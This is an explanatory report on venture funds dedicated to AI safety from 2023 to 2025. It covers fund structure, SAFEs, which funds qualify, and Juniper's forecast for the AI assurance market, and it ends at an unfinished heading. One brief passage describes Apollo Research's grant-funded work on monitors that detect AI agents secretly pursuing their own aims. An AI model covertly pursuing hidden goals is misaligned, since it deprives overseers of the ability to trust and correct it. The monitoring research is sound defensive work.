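# Venture funds dedicated to AI safety, 2023 to 2025

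## How venture funds work and what AI safety companies sell

A venture fund pools investors' money to buy minority stakes in young companies and returns the proceeds to the investors, usually over about ten years. A dedicated AI safety fund is a for-profit venture fund whose stated main purpose is to back companies that reduce risks from artificial intelligence. A few such funds opened between 2023 and 2025, including Juniper Ventures and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF). Until then, donors and the large AI companies had paid for most work on AI safety, and neither expected to earn a return on it.

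### How a venture fund is built

Limited partners supply most of the money in a venture fund but do not choose its investments. They may be wealthy individuals, foundations, pension funds or other institutions. The general partner, a person or firm, raises the money, picks the companies and runs the fund. Limited partners promise a sum at the start and pay it in instalments when the general partner calls for it. According to Chambers' legal guide *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), most calls come in the first three to five years, when the fund makes its new investments. The general partner usually holds some money back for follow-on rounds, in which a company that has already raised money sells more shares.

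The general partner earns an annual management fee and a share of the profit. Chambers puts the usual fee at 1–3% of the money promised, and many funds later charge it only on the money invested. The industry calls a 2% fee plus 20% of the profit above an agreed benchmark "2 and 20" (US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2024). Suppose a $10 million fund charges 2% of the full sum each year for ten years. The fees total $2 million, or $200,000 a year to pay everyone who works on the fund, which leaves $8 million to invest. If the investments return $30 million, the profit is $20 million. Assuming there is no benchmark to clear, the general partner takes $4 million of that profit and the limited partners receive $26 million. If the investments return only $8 million, the limited partners lose a fifth of their money, and the general partner still collects the fees.

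Shares in a private company have few buyers, so a fund normally gets its money out only when another firm buys the company or the company lists on a stock exchange. This is why venture funds, as the SEC notes, typically last at least ten years. A fund that opened in 2024 may not have a final result before 2034.

Outsiders can see little of this in the meantime. A US fund that raises money privately generally files a short notice called Form D, which lists its officers, the size of the offering and the date of the first sale. It does not have to publish its holdings or returns. A fund of up to $12 million can have up to 250 investors, while a larger one must normally stop at 100 or admit only very wealthy investors and institutions.

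### Why one or two companies decide the result

Most young companies fail, and a few succeed enormously. In CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), Scott Shane, an entrepreneurship professor who also runs an early-stage fund, describes a hypothetical portfolio of 100 investments of $1 million each, consistent with the research on venture returns.

| Companies | Each returns | Total proceeds |
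|---|---|---|
| 60 | nothing | $0 |
| 25 | 1.8 times the investment | $45 million |
| 10 | 5 times | $50 million |
| 4 | 18 times | $72 million |
| 1 | 50 times | $50 million |

Shane gives the total as $260 million, but his figures add up to $217 million, of which the best five companies return 56%. The other ninety-five return just the $95 million invested in them, so an investor who missed all five would break even before fees and lose money after them. A fund that picked twenty of the hundred at random would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all five.

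*What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) shows the same pattern in real data from AngelList, a platform for investing in startups. A few huge winners pulled the average up so far that an investor who bought a slice of every early-stage deal would have beaten roughly three-quarters of funds. Shane adds that about 90% of early-stage investors do worse, after fees, than a fund tracking the Nasdaq stock index. A small fund can therefore do badly through bad luck or look brilliant because of one company, so a few years of results are weak evidence of its skill.

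### Rounds, dilution and the SAFE

Companies raise money in rounds. Pre-seed money comes first and often goes to founders with little more than an idea. Seed money pays for product development and market research. A Series A round commonly follows once a company has its first customers and some proof that the product works, and later rounds (Series B, C and so on) pay for expansion. Each round creates new shares, so existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company afterwards, which investors call dilution. Their shares can still be worth more than before if the company has become more valuable.

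Many companies at the earliest stages raise money through a SAFE, or Simple Agreement for Future Equity, instead of selling shares. The investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells shares at a set price. Y Combinator, a Californian programme that trains and funds startups, created the contract in 2013, and the startups it funds have raised over $15 billion with it, according to Y Combinator's *The SAFE*.

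Usually the two sides negotiate only the valuation cap, the highest company value at which the SAFE converts into shares. Under the current version of the contract, the investor's stake at conversion is at least the sum invested divided by the cap. Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide* gives the example of a founder who wants to raise $1 million and give up 15% of the company. The cap is then $1 million ÷ 0.15, or about $6.7 million, and an investor who puts in $500,000 gets about 7.5%. If the Series A investors later value the company at $20 million before their own money goes in, the SAFE holders' 15% converts into shares worth about $3 million. If they value it below the cap, the SAFE holders get more than 15%.

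The new shares then dilute those stakes. In another of the guide's examples, new shares for investors and staff make up 39.4% of the company after the Series A, which reduces an earlier 15% holding to 9.1%.

A SAFE has no expiry date. If someone buys the company before the SAFE converts, the holder gets the greater of the original investment and the share of the sale price implied by the cap. If the company closes, the holder can claim the original investment only after lenders are repaid, and there is rarely much left. A SAFE also lacks the board seat, veto rights and information rights that often come with a priced round, so an investor who holds only a SAFE has few formal ways to object if a company drops its safety product for something that sells better.

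### How an investment differs from a grant

A grantmaker does not expect its money back. It judges a grant by whether the research got done and was useful. It can stop funding a project by not renewing the grant, though some grants run for years. Open Philanthropy, long the largest donor in AI safety, gave $11 million over five years to CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley.

A company that sells shares does not have to repay the money, but its investors expect to sell the shares later for more than they paid. When a venture fund sells its shares, it keeps part of the profit and passes the rest of the proceeds to its limited partners. A donor who becomes a limited partner may therefore recover the money and give it away again. The fund's financial success depends on the price of the shares, which can rise or fall whether or not the company's product prevents harm.

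A fund that wants to stop supporting a company can refuse to join its next round, but it cannot normally recall money it has already paid. Other investors may read the refusal as a bad sign, which can hurt the company more than the missing money does.

### What "AI safety" covers

"AI safety" has no settled meaning. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), working with more than 100 experts, took a broad view of it in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, they divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons), malfunctions, and systemic risks such as damage to the labour market. Malfunctions range from a chatbot misstating a refund policy to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The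 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise includes both routine system testing and the assessment of loss-of-control risk in its research agenda.

Many people in the field use "AI safety" more narrowly, to mean preventing catastrophes from future AI systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls this the Catastrophic Conception. According to the paper, this usage is as old as the phrase, but there is no sharp line between catastrophic and lesser harms.

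AI safety also overlaps with security. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports a proposal to reserve "safety" for keeping an AI system from harming its surroundings and "security" for protecting the system from attackers. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also separates the two, and puts everything from immediate failures to existential dangers under safety. The distinction is hard to maintain in a product, since a filter that catches a malicious instruction to a bank's AI agent both stops an attacker and prevents a harmful action.

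An investor's definition of AI safety determines which companies qualify. The bank's filter is an AI safety product under the broad definition but probably not under the one limited to catastrophic risks. A fund using the broad definition could honestly call itself an AI safety fund without investing in any company whose work bears on loss of control.

### What companies can sell, and to whom

Much of what AI safety companies sell is AI assurance, which means testing, monitoring, securing and certifying AI systems so that others have grounds to trust them. AI developers can buy tests that check a model for dangerous abilities before its release. They can also buy tools for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs.

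Firms that use AI have other needs. *AI Safety Needs Startups* (Landes and Mawby, 2026) compares using an AI application to paying by card. A card payment passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor and a card network, each of which can catch fraud, before it reaches the bank. A user's request to an AI application likewise passes through filters, software that chooses which model to use, and monitoring tools on its way to a model that another company built. Companies could sell safety checks for each stage. As AI agents begin to make purchases and run code on their own, they add more stages to check.

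An insurer that covers losses from AI has to estimate how likely they are, and could pay for audits or make them a condition of cover. Governments can buy tests for their own use, and can also create demand by law. Landes and Mawby point out that a government can more easily require a safeguard that companies can already buy.

Lukas Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, a safety company that went through Y Combinator's programme and sells mainly to researchers. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, he wrote that customers in this field are often researchers or governments, that there are not many of them, and that the market was still very small, although forecasters expected it to grow. He recommended charging more, since a buyer with no alternative supplier will haggle before walking away. Firms that use AI are far more numerous, but they have most reason to pay for protection against failures and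 attacks that would cost them money this year. A company working on loss of control therefore probably has to rely on sales to researchers and governments.

### Who paid before, and what investors might add

That shortage of customers largely explains why grants funded early safety work. The worst dangers were in the future and threatened the public more than any particular buyer. Few businesses used large language models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so few had to worry about those models failing.

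McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), updated in January 2025, counts only work on risks from advanced AI. By his figures, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on such work in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million. McAleese also estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, together spent $32 million a year on their own safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the likely number of staff by typical pay and doubled the result to cover other costs. The team sizes are guesses, so the total is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

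Grant funding was fragile because it came from so few donors. The FTX Future Fund, a charity that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and by McAleese's estimate granted about $32 million to AI safety by August. FTX went bankrupt that November, and recipients had to return many of the later donations. According to *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* (Thibodeau, 2025), by April 2025 people in AI safety were increasingly encouraging one another to found companies, partly because grant money was lacking and partly because a company might have a larger effect on society.

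Landes and Mawby hope, first, that private investment will bring more money. Neither is neutral, since Landes works for BlueDot, which trains would-be founders, and Mawby is building a safety company. They put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025 and point to one startup, Flapping Airplanes, that raised $180 million in a single round, which they liken to the yearly giving of some of the largest safety grantmakers. The largest gives more than that. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and would give $1 billion in 2026. Grants were much scarcer when the first dedicated fund opened.

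Their other arguments would hold even if grants were plentiful. A company can offer skilled staff equity, which a charity cannot. It can build safeguards into systems that thousands of people use, whereas a research paper makes systems safer only if someone acts on it. A company can also learn from its sales whether anyone wants its product, while a research group can spend years on the wrong problem as long as it keeps persuading its donors. This last argument is strongest for products that address failures customers already experience. Petersson concedes that when the danger is still in the future, a founder can hardly tell whether people want the product.

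## Which funds are dedicated to AI safety

Many general venture firms have bought shares in AI safety companies, but this report counts a fund as dedicated only if it is for-profit, its managers state that its main purpose is to reduce risks from AI, and it launched between 2023 and 2025. Juniper Ventures, SAIF and Halcyon Ventures meet all three criteria. Several better-known investors that often appear beside them in lists of AI safety funders do not.

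Purpose is the hardest part of the test to apply. Every for-profit fund is meant to make money, so this part depends on how the managers choose companies, and in particular on whether a company that does nothing about AI risk could still qualify. The test counts security as part of "AI safety" because all three funds use the term that broadly. It also relies on what managers say, so a fund could pass and then invest in companies that do little for safety.

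Searching only for the phrase "AI safety" would miss some dedicated funds and pick up general investors who mention safety in passing. Mike McCormick, Halcyon's founder, said on The Delphi Podcast in October 2025 that he almost never uses the phrase. He explained that many investors associate it with cranks but are keen when he offers them tools for interpretability or insurance against AI failures. Juniper prefers the term "AI assurance".

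### The three that pass

Nick Fitz and Griff Bohm founded **Juniper Ventures** in San Francisco. Fitz had co-founded Momentum, which used AI to help organisations deal with their donors, and Bohm had started three businesses and sold two, according to *Juniper Ventures*, a profile published by MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. Fitz and Bohm launched their first fund in 2024, according to DNV, a Norwegian certification company that later invested in their second fund and describes the firm as "dedicated exclusively" to AI assurance. Fitz's NFX investor profile, *Nick Fitz*, gives his aim as making AI "safe, secure and beneficial for humanity".

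Juniper defines assurance broadly. The list on MATS covers energy, hardware, physical networking, audits, model testing, interpretability, insurance and policy. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is clearly safety work, but an energy company belongs on the list only if a secure power supply counts as part of making AI trustworthy. Managers who interpret the list loosely could invest in fairly ordinary infrastructure businesses.

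Juniper Ventures invests mainly at the pre-seed and seed stages and offers help with fundraising, hiring, product development and governance, according to its profile in the investor database F4 Fund. Its platform partner, a role that usually involves helping companies after the investment, is Esben Kran, who founded the research organisation Apart Research. Through MATS, Juniper also mentors researchers who have not yet started a company, for one or two hours a week. It expects some of them to found or join assurance companies, so the partners can get to know possible founders before there is a company to invest in.

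Geoff Ralston launched the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF) in 2025. He had been a partner at Y Combinator from 2011 and its president from 2019 to 2022, and had personally invested in more than 100 companies, according to MATS's *Geoff Ralston*.

Ralston's announcement, *Accelerating Safely*, leaves little doubt that his fund is dedicated to AI safety. He wrote that he would consider anything related to AI safety or security. His examples include better information security, tools that help people spot disinformation, early warning of new pathogens, and tools for alignment (getting a model to act as people intend). He also wanted superhuman forecasting software and tools for negotiating treaties. The last two would use AI to help people handle danger, but would not necessarily make any AI system safer.

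In a later article, *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston described investors in safety startups as "chasing returns". SAIF still counts as dedicated to AI safety because it uses safety to decide which companies are eligible, even if it invests in them for profit.

SAIF invests earlier than most funds. Its first cheque is small, and much of what it offers is Ralston's time. He holds weekly office hours with each startup, which must limit how many he can take on at once. He also coaches founders who are applying to Y Combinator. In *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, McKay concluded from this coaching that SAIF is meant as a step before an accelerator, not as a backer throughout a company's life. The listing *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* also mentions introductions to larger investors and corporate partners, and help with closing a seed round.

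**Halcyon Ventures.** Mike McCormick was a partner at GPV, a venture firm managing more than $1 billion, until 2022. He told the Delphi Podcast that investment committees can be hard to convince of unusual ideas, and that equity investment is a narrow tool for AI safety, which also needs research, policy work and public communication. After leaving GPV, he began making grants and set up the nonprofit Halcyon Futures, which gives grants, helps people start organisations and advises experienced founders and executives who want to move into the field.

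The fund came after the nonprofit, but its exact start date is uncertain. McCormick said in October 2025 that he had added it "only recently". A copy of his career profile, *Mike Mccormick*, dates the fund to 2025 and the nonprofit to 2022, whereas his own description on FounderLodge dates Halcyon to 2023. The profile also mixes the fund's investments with his earlier ones, so the deal dates don't show when the fund began. The fund still falls within the period, because McCormick started it well after the nonprofit and before October 2025.

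McCormick wants Halcyon to be a company's first investor, though it also joins second rounds. A quarter to a third of its investments had come through the nonprofit's work with people changing careers. Eric Ho, for example, was running a recruitment startup when he began to worry about advanced AI. Halcyon gave him and a colleague grants to leave, introduced them to researchers at a retreat, and invested when they founded the interpretability company Goodfire. McCormick says that most people come more for the contacts than the money, and that most of the people Halcyon works with have received no grant.

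Halcyon's purpose is less clear than Juniper's. The organisation backs projects in AI safety, biosecurity and critical cybersecurity, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, and its biosecurity projects include protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. McCormick reasons that AI could help an amateur make a pandemic virus, so masks and vaccines are the last defence if a model's safeguards fail. However, the same masks would work against a natural pandemic. These projects are listed for Halcyon as a whole, and its venture fund may be more selective. Halcyon Ventures counts as an AI safety fund here because McCormick built the organisation around the dangers of advanced AI, but a stricter reader could reasonably call it a general security fund.

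### Recent funds with a wider purpose

Mythos Ventures comes closest to being dedicated to AI safety. Vishal Maini, a former DeepMind researcher, founded it in 2023 and had raised its first fund by that September, according to Bloomberg's *Google DeepMind Alum Raises $14 Million for New AI Venture Firm* (2023). He told Bloomberg that safe and ethical AI development would remain his priority. The firm's launch announcement also commits it to reducing AI risk, partly by analysing each company's risks before investing.

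The same announcement describes the team as generalists who invest in everything from hardware to consumer and business applications. They look for companies that more advanced AI will not make obsolete, that offer very large improvements over existing products, and whose technology benefits society. A company can meet the last criterion by reducing catastrophic risk or by solving another large social problem. The first three companies that Mythos named were a research assistant, a maker of stone-carving robots and a property valuation service. Mythos checks its investments for safety but does not specialise in it, so it does not meet the purpose test.

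Babuschkin Ventures is newer and harder to classify. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI with Elon Musk, announced the firm when he left in August 2025, saying that he wanted to work on AI that is "safe and beneficial to humanity". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the firm would support AI safety and invest in startups building AI and agentic systems that "advance humanity". Taken literally, the second aim allows it to invest in almost any kind of company, whether or not that company works on safety. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) confirms that Babuschkin left to start a venture firm. It is unclear whether he is investing other people's money or only his own, so it is also unclear whether the firm is a fund. Its stated purpose is too broad to count as dedicated to AI safety, although a portfolio made up mostly of safety companies would be a good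 reason to reconsider.

The Anthology Fund is not a safety fund, though it is easily mistaken for one because Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused developer, helps run it. Menlo Ventures, a large Californian venture firm, supplies the money. Anthropic said in its announcement that the fund was meant to speed up the development of AI applications, particularly in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Menlo Ventures' *Powering AI Innovation* (2024) states that founders do not have to build on Anthropic's model Claude.

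The Anthology Fund is a venture fund and falls within the 2023 to 2025 period, but it is not dedicated to AI safety. Its interests include tools for trust and safety, and it has invested in Goodfire. However, Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* lists Goodfire alongside a voice dictation app and a company making AI for tax teams, and gives the fund's goal as backing the most promising teams in AI. Some of its investments go to companies of strategic benefit to Anthropic.

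### Older investors

Lionheart Ventures, founded by David Langer, invests in both AI and mental health technology. According to *Lionheart Ventures*, a page on the website of Langer's old Oxford college, St Anne's, the firm had an intern in 2022, so it was operating before the period began. The former intern describes its goal as making humanity more resilient and lowering existential risk, which sounds close to the purpose of a dedicated fund. Lionheart has since raised money for a second fund, but that fund would not qualify as dedicated to AI safety either. According to Venture Capital Journal's *Lionheart Ventures raises $10m for Fund II, target size unknown*, the firm invests in AI, mental health technology and "impact-related companies", so it can back a mental health startup that does nothing to reduce risk from AI.

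Jaan Tallinn's Metaplanet falls outside this report's definition because it predates 2023 and invests more broadly than AI safety. According to its company profile, it was founded in 2011 and had more than 150 startups in its portfolio by 2023. It is an evergreen investor, meaning that it has no fixed end date and can keep reinvesting its proceeds. It backs science-heavy companies that might support humanity's long-term survival, and separately funds non-commercial research into existential risks from AI.

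Polaris Ventures, now called Macroscopic Ventures, does not count as a venture fund dedicated to AI safety, because it is a nonprofit that also supports other causes. It was founded in Switzerland in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris in July 2022, according to EA Forum. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* reports that it gave around $30 million in grants in 2025 and that its past investments include shares in two early Anthropic rounds. As a nonprofit, it has no limited partners to pay, so it can put any profit from those shares back into its causes. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists animal welfare and the dangers of fanatical ideologies among these causes, alongside AI.

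### Grants, accelerators and investor networks

The AI Safety Fund has almost the same name as SAIF, but it makes grants and takes no stake in the organisations it supports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set it up in October 2023 to pay for independent research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum, an industry body founded by the four companies, now manages the fund.

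Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has received both grant money and venture investment. In December 2025 it was among 11 organisations sharing more than $5 million in grants, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Its grant is for monitors that use only what can be observed from outside the model to try to detect an AI agent secretly pursuing its own aims. Apollo was also one of the first three investments of Juniper's second fund.

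Seldon Labs, a for-profit company that runs an accelerator for AI security and assurance startups, is the nearest to a dedicated fund. It planned to take five to ten teams from January to April 2026, give them money at the start, and help them choose a problem, find customers and set up their governance. It narrowly fails to qualify as a fund because the SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) it offered investors on the funding site Manifund would give them part of Seldon itself rather than a share of a pool managed on their behalf.

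Seldon and Juniper are closely linked. Esben Kran co-founded Seldon and is a partner at Juniper, and Nick Fitz advises Seldon. Workshop Labs, which builds private AI environments for sensitive data, joined Seldon's first batch and later became an early investment of Juniper's second fund. Because of the links between Seldon and Juniper, their support is weaker evidence that Workshop Labs was promising than two independent judgements would be.

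Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found startups, runs a programme called def/acc, short for defensive acceleration. It supports technologies meant to protect people, a category broad enough to include medical diagnosis and even autonomous weapons. The venture firm Fifty Years runs a programme that helps AI researchers start companies "for a safe and aligned future". Both programmes train founders, and neither is a dedicated AI safety fund, though either could produce companies that such a fund could back.

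An investor network does not pool its members' money. Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations, runs one for venture firms and individuals able to invest at least $20,000 a year. Startups pitch to the members, and each member decides alone whether to buy shares. Catalyze Impact expected about two rounds a year, the first in February 2025, and runs a parallel group for donors to nonprofits. The "AI Safety Seed Funding Network" that appears in lists of AI safety funders seems to be the same network under another name. Because no general partner chooses investments for everyone, members may invest in very different companies, and there is no single portfolio whose results can be measured.

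### Other organisations with the same names

Investment databases often confuse these funds with older organisations. Juniper Networks, which makes networking equipment, had a venture arm called Juniper Ventures, and a private equity firm is also called Juniper. StartupIntros' *Juniper Ventures* opens with the AI fund's description of itself, then gives the history of the Juniper Networks arm. Altss' *Juniper Ventures* places the firm in Sunnyvale, quotes an advertisement for networking equipment and calls the strategy generalist. Anyone who applied the three-part test to the Altss entry would reject the AI fund for failing the part about purpose.

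SAIF Partners is an established investor in Asia with no connection to Ralston. Private Equity International's *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* lists Ralston's name and location but includes a news story about SAIF Partners' investment in Tantan, a Chinese dating app. SAIF can also refer to Google's Secure AI Framework, a set of security guidelines, or to the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises international meetings of scientists and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

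The unrelated Halcyon in Washington supports startups in climate, health and what it calls equity technology. It closed a small fund in 2022 and has a sister organisation named Halcyon Venture Partners. StartupIntros' *Halcyon Venture Partners* credits that organisation with a January 2026 investment in a startup called Theorem, alongside "SAIF Partners". The pairing suggests that the database may have confused both AI safety funds with their namesakes. Altss' *Halcyon Ventures* contradicts itself about whether the firm is registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

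Metaplanet shares its name with a Tokyo-listed bitcoin company that has created a subsidiary called Metaplanet Ventures, according to Coin Insider's *Metaplanet Launches $27M Bitcoin Infrastructure Fund*. For all of these names, a database entry for a deal is reliable only if it also identifies the right founders, or if the startup or the fund confirms the deal.

### The verdicts

| Name | Started | Form | Verdict |
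|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper Ventures | 2024 | Venture fund | Dedicated |
| SAIF | 2025 | Venture fund | Dedicated |
| Halcyon Ventures | Probably 2025 | Venture fund beside a nonprofit | Dedicated, with a wider remit |
| Mythos Ventures | 2023 | Venture fund | Fails on purpose |
| Babuschkin Ventures | 2025 | Venture firm, details unclear | Fails on stated purpose |
| Anthology Fund | 2024 | Venture fund financed by Menlo | Fails on purpose |
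| Lionheart Ventures | By 2022 | Venture firm | Fails on date and purpose |
| Metaplanet | 2011 | Evergreen investor | Fails on date and purpose |
| Polaris (now Macroscopic) | 2019 | Nonprofit | Fails on all three |
| AI Safety Fund | 2023 | Grant programme | Fails on form |
| Seldon Labs | Before 2026 | Accelerator | Fails on form |
| Catalyze Impact's network | First round planned for 2025 | Individual investors | Fails on form |

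## The forecast of a large market for AI assurance

A fund can profit from AI safety companies only if they find enough customers, and Petersson, who runs such a company, found very few. But in 2024, the year of its first fund, Juniper Ventures published *Risk & Reward: The 2024 AI Assurance Technology Market Report*, which forecast that annual sales of AI assurance technology (AIAT) would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. Most other forecasts for 2030 are below $20 billion, though they cover fewer products.

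### What Juniper counted

In *Assuring growth*, a briefing for the British think tank the Social Market Foundation, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) adopt Juniper's definition of AIAT as software, hardware and services that help organisations manage risks from AI. They sort the products into five areas, a grouping they describe as their own.

| Area | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Getting AI systems to pursue their developers' goals | Using existing AI to speed up alignment research; preventing failures when several AI systems interact |
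| Security | Protecting AI systems and hardware from theft and disruption | Tamper-proof enclosures for chips; filters on a model's inputs and outputs |
| Auditing | Evaluating risks and checking compliance | Interpretability tools; bias tests; inspections of data centres |
| Risk management | Helping companies and governments oversee AI | Monitoring software; incident response software; controlled access to parts of a model |
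| Digital authentication | Identifying AI-generated content and AI agents | Watermarks; IDs for agents; content moderation |

Many of these products barely existed in 2024. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways contrast AIAT with a British government catalogue of assurance techniques already in use, because AIAT also includes technologies that "do not yet exist". A forecaster who counts them has to guess when someone will invent them and what customers will pay.

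Other items on the list are ordinary products with some connection to AI. They include better data encryption, software that tracks the temperature of computer hardware, and "defensive AI", which protects businesses and infrastructure from cyberattacks. Established industries already sell much of this, so the size of the market depends heavily on how many such products count as AI assurance. Juniper's own list at MATS goes further and includes computing power.

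### The growth the forecast requires

The briefing gives Juniper's first and last figures but not the model that connects them, and the later works that repeat the forecast don't explain the model either. Juniper's assumptions about prices, the number of customers and the share of AI spending that goes to assurance are therefore unclear.

To grow from $1.6 billion to $276 billion in seven years, the market has to become 172.5 times as large, which means sales have to grow by a factor of about 2.09 every year.

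| Year | Sales at constant growth |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.6 billion |
| 2024 | $3.3 billion |
| 2025 | $7.0 billion |
| 2026 | $14.5 billion |
| 2027 | $30 billion |
| 2028 | $63 billion |
| 2029 | $132 billion |
| 2030 | $276 billion |

More than half of the market forecast for 2030 is added in the last year, so a market that followed the same path one year late would reach only $132 billion in 2030. Juniper may have assumed slower growth at first and faster growth later, in which case low sales in 2026 would not disprove the forecast. However, each slow year raises the growth rate needed in the remaining years to reach the 2030 figure.

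### What other forecasters count

The UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned an estimate of the UK market from a consultancy, according to Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, and published it in 2024. The consultants found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, which together generate just over £1 billion. Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* gives the 2035 forecast as £6.5 billion.

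Only 84 of those firms specialise in AI assurance. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) describes the £1 billion as revenue, but *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) calls it gross value added. If it is gross value added, the firms' sales are higher, because that measure excludes what they spend on supplies from other businesses.

Global forecasts tend to cover one type of product. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* (CAGR is the compound annual growth rate) counts only off-the-shelf software for governing AI. Gartner (2026) forecasts spending on securing AI, which Okoone's *The $4.8 billion AI-security forecast points to a changing security architecture* describes as software and platforms that protect AI models, AI applications and an organisation's use of AI. Gartner excludes cybersecurity products that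 merely use AI to detect threats, so most "defensive AI" would not count.

Two market-research reports cover "AI trust, risk and security management", an industry label for software and services that overlaps with both of those categories. One is GII's *Global Artificial Intelligence Trust, Risk and Security Management Market* and the other appears in One News Page's *Global AI Trust Risk and Security Management Research*. ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* reports that the research firm Dell'Oro expects its own category, AI systems security, to grow from almost nothing. Morningstar's *Cybersecurity Landscape Report 2026* gives a much higher figure for "AI security", but uses the term to cover automation, identity checks for AI agents and protection for cloud computing.

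| Forecast | What it counts | Starting figure | Final figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | AIAT worldwide, including future products | $1.6 billion (2023) | $276 billion (2030) | 109% |
| DSIT | AI assurance firms in the UK | £1 billion (2024) | £6.5 billion (2035) | About 18% |
| Forrester | Off-the-shelf AI governance software | About $3.3 billion (2024, implied) | $15.8 billion (2030) | 30% |
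| Gartner | Software for securing AI | About $2.8 billion (2026, implied) | $7.7 billion (2028) | About 65% |
| GII | AI trust, risk and security management | $2.5 billion (2024) | $7.7 billion (2030) | 20.5% |
| One News Page | The same category | $1.96 billion (2023) | $7.44 billion (2030) | 21.3% |
| ISE Magazine (Dell'Oro) | AI systems security | Almost nothing | Nearly $8 billion (2030) | Not meaningful |
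| Morningstar | AI security, broadly defined | Not given | $60 billion (2030) | Not given |

The British figures are hard to reconcile with Juniper's. At $1.30 to the pound, £1 billion is about four-fifths of what Juniper estimated for the whole world a year earlier. DSIT must be including much work that Juniper left out of its starting figure, perhaps because most of the 524 firms DSIT counted also do other work. Even so, DSIT expects much slower growth than Juniper does.

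Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had applied Juniper's forecast to Britain. They assumed that the UK would win about 8.5% of world sales, the same share it had of the cybersecurity market in 2022, and estimated UK sales of £18 billion a year by 2030. DSIT's forecast for 2035 is about a third of that. For comparison, DSIT's *Assuring a responsible future for AI* values the UK's cybersecurity assurance industry, which it calls mature, at nearly £4 billion.

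Using the same 8.5% to scale up the British forecast gives a rough world figure of about $100 billion in 2035, or $43 billion in 2030 if growth is steady. Both figures are probably too high, since ICAEW reports that the UK has a larger AI assurance market relative to its economy than the US, Germany or France.

### How much of the gap is definition

Forecasters can disagree even about an established market such as cybersecurity. *Global Security Spend to Exceed $300 Billion in 2026* (Perini and Soltysik, 2026) forecasts security spending of $430 billion in 2029, roughly 40% more than the figure of just over $300 billion in Forrester's *Global Cybersecurity Spending To Exceed $300B By 2029*. By comparison, Juniper's figure for 2030 is 17 times Forrester's for AI governance software and 36 times GII's.

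The starting figures are close. Forrester's growth rate implies sales of about $3.3 billion in 2024, the same as Juniper's market would have reached that year at constant growth. One News Page's figure for 2023 is a little higher than Juniper's. If Juniper's market grew at One News Page's rate of 21.3% a year, it would reach only about $6 billion by 2030, so nearly all of the gap comes from the growth rate.

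A wide definition can itself raise the forecast growth rate, so optimism need not explain all of it. Products that nobody sold in 2023 add nothing to the starting figure but may add a lot to the final one. Adding the 2030 forecasts from Forrester, GII, Dell'Oro and Morningstar allows for this generously and gives about $92 billion. The sum counts some products more than once, but it also leaves out most of the alignment work and hardware on Juniper's list. Juniper's forecast is still three times as large. Very roughly, a wider definition could explain the difference between Forrester's $16 billion and $92 billion, and optimism could explain the remaining factor of three.

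The forecast could also come true without anyone spending more to make AI safe. If "defensive AI" counts as AIAT and security firms build AI into most of their products, much of a $400 billion industry could qualify by 2030. A fund that cites the forecast should therefore say which products it counts, because otherwise no one will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

The most recent evidence suggests that some of the cautious forecasts were too low. Gartner expects sales of almost $7.7 billion in 2028, which GII's forecast reaches only in 2030, although the two categories are not identical. Gartner also expects growth of 68.7% in 2027, well above the 20% to 30% in the older forecasts. But it expects sales of only $4.8 billion that year, compared with $30 billion on Juniper's path. Sales would have to grow sixfold in each of two consecutive years to get from Gartner's figure for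 2028 to Juniper's for 2030.

A small fund could do well in a market much smaller than $276 billion. A company with 5% of Gartner's market in 2028 would have sales of about $385 million, probably enough to repay an early investor many times over. But a smaller market would support fewer such companies, and the price of each investment would matter more. An investor who believed Juniper's forecast might accept a valuation cap too high for an $8 billion market.

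### Whether assurance keeps pace with AI spending

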